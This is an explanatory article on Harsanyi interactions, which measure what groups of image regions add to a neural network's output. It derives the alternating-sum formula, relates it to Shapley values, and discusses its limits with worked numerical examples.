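# Harsanyi Interactions: Measuring What a Group of Image Regions Adds to a Neural Network's Output

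## An image classifier treated as a game among regions

A Harsanyi interaction is a number that measures how much a group of input parts adds to a neural network's output, beyond what the smaller groups inside it already add. For an image classifier, the parts are regions of the picture, such as an ear or a square patch. The measure comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can earn by acting in groups. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to generalize an older measure, the Shapley value. Researchers adopted it for neural networks because people can't tell from a network's parameters, often many millions of them, why it labeled a particular picture "dog".

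Harsanyi interactions belong to a family of methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input and recording how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods, which differ in how they remove a part, which output they record, and how they summarize the results. Most of them give each part its own score, whereas Harsanyi interactions give a score to every group of parts. A picture with two regions is enough to show why scoring groups is worth the extra work.

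### Choosing one number to explain

An image classifier returns one number for each class it can recognize. Its last layer produces raw scores, the logits, which may be positive or negative and of any size. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with logits of 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of dog is 20.1/23.8, or 0.84. The probabilities of cat and car are 0.11 and 0.04.

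The classifier gives each class its own score, and the ear may raise the score for dog while lowering the one for cat. An explanation therefore starts from one class, usually the correct one or the one with the highest score. It also needs a scale, which can be the logit, the probability p, or the log odds, log(p/(1−p)). The log odds are zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. For the dog, they are log(0.84/0.16), about 1.7.

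Measuring the output in logits rather than probabilities can change the explanation. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They discuss gradient-based methods, which can give very different explanations for two networks with identical probabilities when applied to the logits. The same can happen with methods that hide regions. If hiding a patch of background lowers all three logits by 2, the dog logit drops from 3 to 1 and the patch seems important, but the probability of dog is still 0.84.

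Probabilities avoid that problem but flatten out near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.998 adds less than 0.02, even though the combined probability of all other classes falls tenfold. On the log-odds scale, the same rise is from 3.9 to 6.2. Log odds have no ceiling, and because they depend only on the probability, adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. This makes them a sensible default, though other choices are defensible. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) allows either the logit or the log odds in its theory and uses the log odds of the correct class in its image experiments. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes current attribution methods for failing to distinguish clearly between explaining logits and explaining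 probabilities.

### Regions as players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff for every coalition, meaning any set of players that might join forces. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, writes the payoff as v(S), the amount coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Covert and colleagues apply these terms to machine learning, with input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

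For an image, let N be the set of all n regions. A coalition S is any set of regions that stay visible. Masking replaces the content of the other regions with a fixed baseline value, so that they count as absent. The payoff f(S) is a chosen output of the network on the masked image, such as the log odds of "dog". The payoffs depend on the choice of baseline. The network is not retrained on masked images.

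f(N) is the output on the intact picture, and f(∅) is the output with everything masked. Each region is either shown or masked, so n regions give 2^n possible pictures (four for two regions, 1,024 for ten). The game is the complete list of the network's outputs on these pictures. Two networks with different designs define the same game if they produce the same list.

Unlike the players in Shapley's economic games, image regions don't own goods or bargain. Saying that they work together is only a way of describing the list of outputs. Textbook games also give the empty coalition a payoff of zero, whereas a network usually returns nonzero log odds for a fully masked image, so gains have to be measured from f(∅). Another difference is that a region can lower the output. For example, a cat's face next to the dog may well reduce the log odds of "dog".

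### The Shapley value of a region

The marginal contribution of region i to a set L of shown regions is the change in output when i joins them:

f(L∪{i}) − f(L)

This number depends on L. An eye may add a lot to a picture that already shows a nose, but very little to one that shows only grass. Getting one score per region requires a rule for combining the contributions across all the sets L. Covert and colleagues found that the Shapley value was the most popular rule among the methods they surveyed.

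Shapley defines it by a thought experiment. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and record what each one adds to those already present. A player's value is the average of that addition. Written out for image regions, as Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks*, give it, the formula is

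φ(i) = Σ_{L ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |L|! (n − |L| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(L∪{i}) − f(L) ]

where |L| is the number of regions in L. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions of L come before i. There are n! orders in all. The regions of L can arrive in |L|! different ways before i, and the remaining n − |L| − 1 regions in (n − |L| − 1)! ways after it.

One of Shapley's own examples illustrates the weights. Two players each hold a right glove, and a third holds a left glove. A matching pair is worth $1, and a single glove is worth nothing. The three players can arrive in six orders. One right-glove holder completes a pair only by arriving second, directly after the left-glove holder. This happens in one of the six orders, so this player's value is 1/6. The formula gives the same result, since the weight is 1!·1!/3! = 1/6 when n = 3 and |L| = 1. The left-glove holder completes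 a pair whenever they don't arrive first, which is four of the six orders, so their value is 4/6. The other right-glove holder's value is also 1/6, so the three values add up to $1.

For any image, the Shapley values of all regions sum to f(N) − f(∅), the difference between the network's output on the intact image and its output on the fully masked one. Regions that make the same marginal contribution to every set get the same value, and a region that never changes the output gets zero. If a game is the sum of two others, each region's value in it is the sum of its values in those two. The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all these properties, which explains much of its appeal.

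### Different networks, same scores

With only two regions, an eye and a nose, there are two orders of arrival, and the formula shrinks to

φ(eye) = ½ [ f({eye}) − f(∅) ] + ½ [ f({eye, nose}) − f({nose}) ]

with the matching expression for the nose. The table applies it to three invented networks, with log odds chosen so that f(∅) = 0.

| How the regions act | f({eye}) | f({nose}) | f({eye, nose}) | φ(eye) | φ(nose) |
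|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the pair has an effect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Either one is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the network where each region adds its own share, the eye contributes 2 whether it comes first or second. In the network where only the pair has an effect, the eye contributes 0 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its average is also 2. Somebody who sees only the scores cannot tell which network produced them. But when the nose is covered, the eye still yields half of the output in the first network and nothing in the second.

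Averaging a feature's contribution over different orders of addition hides how that contribution depends on the order. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) starts from this observation and examines that dependence. If two features work only in combination, each contributes mainly when it is added after the other.

The problem remains with three regions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, where the features are independent and average zero. When all three features equal 1, they get the same Shapley value, even though X₁ acts alone and X₂ and X₃ act only through their product. Changing either X₂ or X₃ also has twice the impact of changing X₁.

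*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a partial answer, from tabular data, to how often this matters in practice. Oh compared each feature's effect when it is the only feature taken from the case under study with its effect when all the other features of that case are also present. Based on these two effects and the effect of the remaining features, Oh assigned each feature one of six labels, such as "standalone", "amplified" or "redundant". Across eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, received different labels, so the ambiguity is evidently not confined to invented examples. The exact share depends on the thresholds Oh set for what counts as a relevant effect, and the data were tables, such as insurance or medical records, rather than images.

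Oh's comparison also suggests giving each region two scores, a remedy that takes less computation than scoring groups. In the table, the eye's effect alone and its effect next to the nose are 2 and 2 in the first network, 0 and 4 in the second, and 4 and 0 in the third, so two scores are enough to distinguish these networks. With more regions, two scores can fail to distinguish networks. For example, with four regions a, b, c and d, one network's output might rise by 4 when a and b are both visible and by another 4 when c and d are. A second network might follow the same rule for the pairs a, c and b, d. In both networks, every region adds 0 on its own and 4 when the other three are present, and has a Shapley value of 2. A reader can tell from these scores that every region depends on some other region, but not which one. Oh's method needs a separate, pairwise step to find a feature's partner.

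### What a group adds

Cheng and colleagues score the group itself. They start from the joint gain of a set of regions, f(S) − f(∅), and subtract the sum of the gains that the regions produce individually. For the eye and nose in the table, the joint gain is 4 in all three networks, while the individual gains sum to 4, 0 and 8. The difference separates the three networks, which the Shapley value could not do. It is 0 where each region adds its own share, 4 where only the pair has an effect, and −4 where either region is enough.

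Such a difference depends on the scale of the output, so a group's effect means little unless the scale is stated. The first network's log odds of 0, 2, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. In probabilities, the eye and the nose each add 0.38 alone but only 0.48 together, which is 0.28 less than the sum of their separate gains. Two regions that act separately in log odds thus appear to overlap in probabilities.

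For three or more regions, we must also subtract what each smaller group adds beyond the individual gains. Suppose an eye, a nose and an ear each add 1 on their own, the eye and nose add a further 2 whenever both are visible, and the output with all three visible is 5 above f(∅). Subtracting the three individual gains leaves 2. The eye and nose produce this 2 without the ear, so we subtract it too, which leaves 0 for the group of three.

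Cheng and colleagues use a dog's head as an example. The effect of the eye, nose and ear as a group is their joint gain minus the effects of each single part and each pair. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the whole output gain as a sum of benefits from a head pattern, a torso pattern, a tail pattern and so on, each formed by its own set of image patches.

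The interaction effect I(S) of a group of regions S is the amount the group adds to the network's output that none of its smaller subgroups adds. It can be computed directly as an alternating sum of the outputs f(L) over the subsets L of S. A picture with n regions has 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more regions, so a picture with ten regions has 1,013 such groups.

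## The alternating-sum formula for a group's effect

For a group S of two or more regions, Cheng and colleagues write the subtraction of smaller effects as

I(S) = [ f(S) − f(∅) ] − Σ_{i ∈ S} [ f({i}) − f(∅) ] − Σ_{L ⊊ S, |L| ≥ 2} I(L)

The first bracket is the joint gain, the middle sum adds up the individual gains, and the last sum runs over all smaller groups L inside S. The definition is recursive, because computing the effect of a triple requires the effects of its three pairs. For a group of ten regions, it requires the effects of all 1,012 smaller groups inside it.

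Substituting the definitions into one another removes the recursion. What remains is a formula that contains only outputs of the network.

### Two regions, then three

Take an eye and a nose, and write f(en) for the output when both are visible. A pair contains no smaller groups of two or more, so the last sum is empty:

I(en) = [ f(en) − f(∅) ] − [ f(e) − f(∅) ] − [ f(n) − f(∅) ]
= f(en) − f(e) − f(n) + f(∅)

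The output f(∅) is subtracted once and added twice, which leaves one added copy. The four terms can be regrouped as [f(en) − f(e)] − [f(n) − f(∅)], which is the nose's marginal contribution when the eye is already visible, minus its marginal contribution when added to a fully masked image. A pair's effect is therefore how much one region changes the other's contribution, and it is the same whichever region is added last.

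With an ear as a third region, the recursion subtracts three individual gains and three pair effects from the joint gain. It helps to follow each output separately:

- f(en) appears only in I(en), which is subtracted, so it ends up with a minus sign. The same goes for the other two pairs.
- f(e) gets a minus sign from the eye's own gain and a plus sign from each of the two pairs that contain the eye, which leaves one plus.
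- f(∅) gets one minus from the joint gain, three pluses from the individual gains and three minuses from the pairs, which leaves one minus.

The result is

I(enr) = f(enr) − f(en) − f(er) − f(nr) + f(e) + f(n) + f(r) − f(∅)

The formula adds an output if an even number of the group's regions are masked in the image that produced it, and subtracts the output if the number is odd.

### The effects in a dog's head

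The table applies these formulas to invented log odds for the class "dog".

| Visible regions | Output f | Effect I of the same set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| eye | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| nose | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |
| ear | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |
| eye, nose | 2.5 | 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| eye, ear | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0 |
| nose, ear | 1.3 | 1.3 − 1.0 − 0.3 + 0 = 0 |
| eye, nose, ear | 4.0 | 4.0 − 2.5 − 0.8 − 1.3 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 − 0 = 1.2 |

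The eye and nose together add 1.0 more to the network's output than the sum of what they add separately. The ear adds 0.3 when all other regions are masked, and it adds the same amount when only the eye or only the nose is also visible, so the eye-ear and nose-ear pairs each have an effect of zero. When the eye and nose are both visible, the ear adds 1.5. Of that, 0.3 is the ear's own effect, and the other 1.2 appears only when all three regions are visible.

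The effects sum to 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 4.0, the output with all three regions visible.

### The general formula and the exact match

For a group of any size, the formula is

I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} f(L)

The sum covers 2^|S| images, one for each way of showing some, all or none of the regions in S. The exponent |S| − |L| is the number of regions of S that are masked in each image.

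To prove the formula, it is convenient to let it cover the smallest sets too. It gives I({i}) = f({i}) − f(∅) for a single region and I(∅) = f(∅) for the empty set. With these two additions, the recursive definition becomes a single statement for every set S:

f(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} I(T)

There is one such equation for each of the 2^n sets. If we solve them in order of set size, each equation has only one unknown left, so there is exactly one solution. If the alternating sums satisfy all the equations, they must be that solution.

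Insert the alternating sum for each I(T) on the right-hand side, and count how often a particular output f(L) occurs. It occurs once for every set T that contains L and lies within S. Suppose k regions of S are missing from L. There are C(k, m) ways to add m of them to L, where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from k, and each of the resulting sets contributes f(L) with the sign (−1)^m. The total coefficient of f(L) is

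Σ_{m=0}^{k} C(k, m) (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k

This is zero whenever k is at least 1. If the ear is one of the missing regions, for example, we can pair each set T that lacks the ear with the same set plus the ear. The two have opposite signs, so they cancel. Only f(S), with k = 0, remains, and its coefficient is 1, so the right-hand side equals f(S), as required.

This way of recovering individual terms from their sums is called Möbius inversion. The linear map from the 2^n outputs to the 2^n effects is the Möbius transform. The inverse map, from effects to outputs, uses only addition.

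The equality holds for every set S, so the effects reproduce the network's output on all 2^n masked images as well as on the intact one. For example, with only the eye and ear visible, the relevant effects are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the output of 0.8. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove this exact match in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* and call it faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues call it the universal matching property.

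Ren, Li and colleagues also prove that no other assignment of effects to groups gives the match. This uniqueness depends on counting an effect only when the whole group is visible. Zhang and colleagues also allow OR effects, which count when at least one region of a group is visible. Ten regions then have 2,048 effects but still only 1,024 outputs, so matching the outputs exactly no longer determines each effect.

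### Harsanyi's dividends

Papers on neural networks usually credit the formula to Harsanyi's *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), but Dehez, in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (2015), traces the idea to a 1959 work by Harsanyi. Harsanyi wanted to determine what each player should receive. Hart explains in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* that Harsanyi's solution was for games with nontransferable utility, where players can't simply compensate one another in a common currency.

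Dehez recounts that Shapley showed in 1953 that every game is a unique weighted sum of unanimity games. The unanimity game for a coalition T assigns 1 to any coalition that includes all of T, and 0 to any other. Harsanyi later interpreted the weight of T as a dividend that its members can divide among themselves. Dehez writes out the dividends for one, two and three players. They match the expressions derived above for the eye, nose and ear, except that f(∅) is missing because a game assigns 0 to the empty coalition.

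In Shapley's glove game, one player holds a left glove and two players each hold a right glove. The left-glove holder has a dividend of 1 with each right-glove holder, because together they can make a matching pair worth $1. The two right-glove holders have a dividend of 0 with each other. All three players together still own only one matching pair, so their joint dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This negative dividend cancels the second dollar that the two pairs would otherwise contribute to the total. It does not mean that anyone loses money when the third player joins.

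### Effects as switches

The exact match allows each effect to be treated as a switch that is on when all regions of its group are visible and off otherwise. Let the variables e, n and r equal 1 when the eye, nose or ear is visible and 0 when it is masked. The dog's head then has the output

f = 0.5e + 1.0n + 0.3r + 1.0en + 1.2enr

The product enr equals 1 only if e, n and r all equal 1, like a logical AND. Masking the ear sets r to 0, which removes the ear's own 0.3 and the triple's 1.2. The remaining terms add up to 2.5, the output for the eye and nose.

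Masking a region removes the effect of every group that contains it, which is half of all 2^n sets, and doesn't change the effects of the others. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bird's forehead, eyes and beak in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. Masking the forehead removes the effect of all three parts as a group, but not the effect of the eyes and beak as a pair.

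I(S) is a fixed number for a given image, network and baseline, and masking only determines whether it counts toward the output. Several papers loosely write that I(S) becomes zero when a region of S is masked. Ren, Zhou and colleagues use one symbol for the fixed number and another for its contribution to the output on a particular masked image.

A group's effect is a fixed number for a given picture, but it changes from one picture to another. Ren, Li and colleagues point out that a set of pixels covering a cat's head in one image may cover nothing meaningful in a picture of a bus, where its effect will probably be close to zero.

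An AND effect describes how the output responds to masking. It doesn't imply that the network contains a neuron for dogs' heads or computes an AND anywhere. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the effects to the network as a whole, and distinguish this from research on the roles of individual neurons or circuits.

### What a negative effect means

A group has a negative effect when its output is less than the sum of the effects of all the smaller groups inside it. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, show examples from PointNet, a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes given as clouds of points. They used the parts of a motorbike as regions. The light, front wheel and middle frame had a positive effect as a group in all five motorbikes pictured, while the handle, front wheel and front frame usually had a negative one.

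The negative sign alone doesn't show that the second group looks unlike a motorbike to the network. In the earlier example where either the eye or the nose was enough, the pair's effect was −4 because the two regions were redundant. Suppose that in another network each region alone gives 2 and both together give 0, again with f(∅) = 0. The pair's effect is also 0 − 2 − 2 = −4, but here it is negative because the regions cancel each other's contribution.

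If both regions are visible and we then mask the nose, the output stays the same in the network where the regions overlap but rises by 2 in the network where they conflict. We need the single-region effects, which are 4 and 2, to tell the two cases apart.

A region can also lower the output without any negative group effect. If a cat's face lowers the log odds of "dog" by 2 no matter what else is visible, its own effect is −2, and every larger group that contains it has an effect of zero.

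### Why everything outside the group stays masked

The alternating sum for a group uses only subsets of that group, so all other regions are masked in every image it needs. It may seem more natural to measure a pair in its usual surroundings. For the dog's eye and nose, that would mean keeping the ear visible in all four images:

f(enr) − f(er) − f(nr) + f(r) = 4.0 − 0.8 − 1.3 + 0.3 = 2.2

The pair's effect with the ear masked was 1.0. The difference, 1.2, is precisely the effect of the triple. This is no coincidence. Ren, Li and colleagues prove that if a set C of other regions stays visible, the alternating sum for S equals

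Σ_{C′ ⊆ C} I(S ∪ C′)

This is the effect of S plus the effects of all larger groups formed by adding regions from C. Leaving the background visible therefore mixes the pair's effect with those of larger groups. Adding the pair's 2.2 to the triple's 1.2 would then count the 1.2 twice, giving a total of 5.2 instead of 4.0. Masking everything outside the group prevents this double counting.

It also means that the effect of an eye and nose is the same whether the original photograph showed grass or a sofa behind them, provided the masked images are identical. The drawback is that small groups are measured on nearly empty pictures. With ten regions, the four images used to compute a pair's effect each have at least eight regions masked, and the network may have seen nothing like them during training.

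For the eye and nose, 2.2 better measures how much the two regions depend on each other when the ear is visible, while 1.0 is the right term for splitting the output into parts that add up.

### Seven properties of the formula

Game theorists often justify a measure by listing properties, or axioms, that a reasonable measure should have. Ren, Li and colleagues prove that the Harsanyi dividend has seven such properties.

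| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The effects of all sets sum to f(N). | The dog's head effects sum to 4.0. |
| Linearity | If one network's output is always the sum of two others' outputs, its effects are the sums of theirs. | Doubling every output doubles every effect. |
| Dummy | A region that adds the same amount in every context has no effect as part of a larger group. | If f(enr) were 2.8, the ear would always add 0.3, and the triple's effect would be 0. |
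| Symmetry | Two regions that contribute equally to every set of other regions have equal effects, alone and with the same partners. | If f(e) were 1.0 and f(er) were 1.3, the eye and nose would have equal effects, as would their pairs with the ear. |
| Anonymity | Renaming or reordering the regions leaves the effects unchanged. | Listing the ear first still gives 1.2 for the triple. |
| Recursion | Adding region i to a group S gives the effect of S with i visible throughout, minus the effect of S with i masked. | For the eye and nose plus the ear, 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. |
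| Interaction distribution | If the output is c when all of T is visible and 0 otherwise, T has the effect c and every other set has none. | A network that outputs 4 only when both the eye and nose are visible has one effect, 4 for the pair. |

By the recursion property, a triple's effect is also the amount by which the third region changes the joint effect of the other two. The ear raises the joint effect of the eye and nose from 1.0 to 2.2, so the triple's effect is 1.2. Similarly, the effect of a group of four is the amount by which the fourth region changes the effect of the other three. This is one reason high-order effects are hard to put into words.

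The interaction distribution property comes closest to what people expect from an explanation. If a network responds to only one combination of regions, the formula assigns the whole effect to that combination and zero to every other group. Linearity extends this to several combinations. For example, a network that adds 4 for an eye and nose and 3 for a tail and paw has those two effects and no others.

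These properties are good reasons to choose this formula over another, but they don't provide separate evidence about a network, because they all follow from the alternating sum and hold whatever the network has learned.

### Which effects count as interactions

Authors disagree about whether to call a single region's effect an interaction. Cheng and colleagues use the term only for groups of two or more regions, and describe f({i}) − f(∅) as the utility of a region working independently. By their definition, the dog's head has four possible interactions, with effects of 1.0, 0, 0 and 1.2. Ren, Li and colleagues also include the three single regions and the empty set, for a total of eight. Zhang and colleagues call single-region effects first-order interactions.

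In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) subtract f(∅) from every output before applying the formula, so the empty set has an effect of zero. This changes no other effect, because the alternating sum for any nonempty group has as many plus signs as minus signs, and the subtracted constant cancels.

Whether single regions count as interactions matters when comparing results. In the dog's head, interactions account for 2.2 of the total output of 4.0 if single regions don't count, and for all of it if they do. A network that only adds up the contributions of ten separate regions has no interactions as Cheng and colleagues use the term, but as many as ten as Zhang and colleagues use it. Zhang and colleagues also report that language models share first- and second-order interactions the most, but the first-order ones concern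 single words or phrases.

### The match holds for any function

The proof of the exact match uses no facts about neural networks. It only needs a number for every set of regions, and those numbers can come from anywhere. Suppose eight rolls of a die supply the outputs for the eye, nose and ear:

| Set | none | e | n | r | en | er | nr | enr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
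| Effect | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −5 |

The effects reproduce every roll. For the nose and ear, for example, 3 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 6. But the effect of 4 doesn't show that the die responds to the combination of a nose and ear.

The main objection to treating Harsanyi interactions as a description of how a network works is that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum and represents nothing the network has learned. Li and Zhang raise this objection, although Zhang's research group developed much of the theory. The transform turns 2^n numbers into 2^n other numbers without losing information. Other reversible transforms would also reproduce the original numbers exactly, but with different terms.

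A single function can have very different Harsanyi effects depending on the baseline values that replace its masked variables. Ren, Zhou and colleagues consider the product (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), which equals 1 at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. With baseline values of 2 for x_p and 3 for x_q, masking either variable makes the product zero, so the only effect is 1 for the pair. With a baseline value of 1 for both variables, there are four effects: 2 for the empty set, −4 for x_p, −3 for x_q, and 6 for the pair. Both sets of effects sum to 1, and each exactly reproduces the outputs obtained with its own baseline. An exact match is therefore no reason to prefer the simple explanation to the complicated one.

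Ren, Li and colleagues argue from the theorem that the effects faithfully represent the network's "inference logic", because they reproduce its output on every masked image. They also note that earlier explanation methods fail to reproduce these outputs. Exact reproduction is an advantage because a large effect can't be an approximation error. But the theorem shows only that the outputs match. A lookup table with the same 2^n outputs would have the same effects as the network, so showing that the effects represent the network's logic requires further evidence.

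Ren, Gao and colleagues list three requirements for treating effects as patterns that a network uses. The effects should match the network's outputs, few of them should be large, and the same groups should have large effects in different images of the same category. Only the match is guaranteed for every function, so evidence that a network uses these patterns must come from the other two requirements.

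Random outputs would generally fail the requirement that few effects be large. If the outputs on all 1,024 masked versions of a ten-region image were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the effect of a group of k regions would have a standard deviation of 2^(k/2). That is 2 for a pair, about 5.7 for a group of five and 32 for all ten regions. Large effects would be common, especially among the biggest groups. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that trained networks averaged only about 10 to 79 salient effects per input, depending on the model, out of as many as 2,048 candidates.

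To test what happens when a network has less to learn, Li and Zhang also trained small networks to infer a location from Wi-Fi signal strengths, using data corrupted with wrong labels or random noise. The effects still added up to the output in every case. But with more corruption, the large effects found in one example were less likely to recur in others, and those that did recur were less consistent in whether they raised or lowered the score.

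## How group effects relate to single-region scores and other group scores

The effects of all groups together determine the network's output on every masked image, so they also determine any score computed from those outputs. A region's Shapley value is a weighted sum of these effects. The group scores that several researchers have proposed as alternatives to the Harsanyi effect are also weighted sums of these effects, and they differ from one another only in their weights.

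### The Shapley value as an equal split

Suppose a single group T has an effect of c and every other group has an effect of zero. The output is c when all of T is visible and 0 otherwise. If the regions arrive one at a time in random order, the output stays at 0 until the last member of T arrives, and that member's marginal contribution is c. All members of T are equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of c/|T|. Regions outside T never change the output, so their Shapley value is 0.

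Every network's output is a sum of such one-group outputs and the constant f(∅). Because the Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, we get

φ(i) = Σ_{T ∋ i} I(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over all groups that contain region i, including i on its own. Each group's effect goes to its members in equal parts. Ren, Gao and colleagues note that Harsanyi had already proved this in 1963.

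In the dog's head, five of the seven effects are nonzero:

| Group | Effect | Eye's share | Nose's share | Ear's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| nose | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| ear | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 |
| eye, nose | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| eye, nose, ear | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Averaging what each region adds over all six orders in which the regions can be added gives the same values. The eye adds 0.5 in the two orders where it comes first and in the one where only the ear comes before it. It adds 1.5 when only the nose comes before it, and 2.7 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is (3 × 0.5 + 1.5 + 2 × 2.7)/6 = 1.4.

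The effects can also be divided unequally. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes a family of rules, the Harsanyi set, in which each group's effect is split among its members in any nonnegative shares that add up to 1. All these rules distribute exactly f(N) − f(∅), but only equal shares produce the Shapley value. For example, if the nose received all of every effect it takes part in, the scores would be 0.5, 3.2 and 0.3, which also sum to 4.0.

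One argument for equal shares is that masking any member removes the group's whole effect, so the outputs give no reason to favor one member over another. Il Idrissi and colleagues are not convinced that the usual axioms are enough to decide how to divide an effect. The axioms govern only how a rule combines the outputs, and no rule can make up for a poor choice of outputs. They would require only that the scores sum to the quantity under study. In one of their examples, a model adds two inputs and does not use a third, which is correlated with one of them. When they divide up the variance of the model's output, the Shapley value gives the unused input a share of ρ²/4, where ρ is the correlation, or 16% of the total when ρ = 0.8. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, gives it zero.

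### What single-region scores predict under masking

The scores 1.4, 1.9 and 0.7 would also be correct for a purely additive network, in which the eye always adds 1.4, the nose 1.9 and the ear 0.7. The two networks respond very differently to masking:

| Visible regions | Dog's-head network | Additive network |
|---|---|---|
| eye | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| nose | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| ear | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| eye, nose | 2.5 | 3.3 |
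| eye, ear | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| nose, ear | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| eye, nose, ear | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the ear masked, the additive network still outputs 3.3, but the real output is 2.5. Adding up Shapley values overestimates the output for every partly masked image here, because the sum still includes the visible regions' shares of the triple's effect when the triple is incomplete.

To predict the consequence of masking correctly, we need whole effects rather than shares. The output f(L∪{i}) is the sum of the effects of all groups inside L∪{i}, and f(L) is the sum over those inside L. The groups that contain i are the only ones left after subtraction, so

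f(L∪{i}) − f(L) = Σ_{L′ ⊆ L} I(L′∪{i})

A region's marginal contribution is its own effect plus the effects of all groups it completes. Covering the ear in the intact picture lowers the output by 1.5, more than twice the ear's Shapley value.

### Why an important region can get a low score

A group's negative effect lowers each member's Shapley value by an equal share. In the earlier network where either the eye or the nose was enough, each region has an effect of 4 on its own and the pair has an effect of −4. Half of the pair's effect goes to each region, so each region's Shapley value is 4 − 2 = 2.

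Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that such losses undervalue inputs that matter to the decision. Their main example has eight inputs in two sets of four, and the output is the sum of the largest value present in each set. The inputs are worth 1, 1, 1 and 4 in one set and 6, 6, 6 and 7 in the other. The input worth 7 has a Shapley value of 2.5, lower than the 3.25 of the input worth 4, though one might expect it to rank higher.

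The group effects explain the reversal. The input worth 7 has an effect of 7 on its own. It is also in three pairs with an effect of −6 each, three triples with an effect of 6 each, and the set of four, with an effect of −6. Its shares of these effects add up to 7 − 9 + 6 − 1.5 = 2.5. Any of the four inputs can supply the first 6 units, so they split those equally, and only the strongest input gets credit for the last unit. For the input worth 4, the other inputs in its set can supply only 1 unit.

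Saturation has a similar effect. In another of their examples, two inputs feed a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at high values. Either input alone brings the output close to its maximum. The pairwise effect of the two inputs is −4.96. The stronger input adds 4.99 by itself, but its Shapley value is 2.51.

The remedy that Chang and colleagues propose starts from how a region's contribution changes as others join. Write

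Δ_{ij} f(T) = f(T∪{i, j}) − f(T∪{i}) − f(T∪{j}) + f(T)

for the amount by which showing region j changes the contribution of region i when the regions in T are also visible. The ear's contribution of 1.5 in last place is its initial 0.3, plus a change of 0 when the eye arrives, plus a change of 1.2 when the nose arrives after the eye. Averaging such sums over all orders gives another exact formula for the Shapley value:

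φ(i) = f({i}) − f(∅) + Σ_{j ≠ i} Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · Δ_{ij} f(T)

Their score, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces every negative Δ_{ij} f(T) in this formula with zero. In the example with eight inputs, it gives 7 to the input worth 7 and 4 to the one worth 4. It leaves the dog's-head scores unchanged because no Δ_{ij} f(T) is negative in that example.

The filter applies to pairwise changes in every context, which is different from dropping negative Harsanyi effects. In Shapley's glove game, for example, filtering the pairwise changes gives 2/3 to the player with the left glove and 1/3 to each player with a right glove. Dropping the negative Harsanyi effect of the three-player group would instead give 1 to the player with the left glove and 1/2 to each of the others.

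Under either filter, the scores no longer add up to the output. In the glove example, they sum to 4/3 or 2 for a pair worth $1, and in the example with eight inputs, they sum to 32 for an output of 11. Chang and colleagues accept this because a fixed total forces redundant inputs to share credit.

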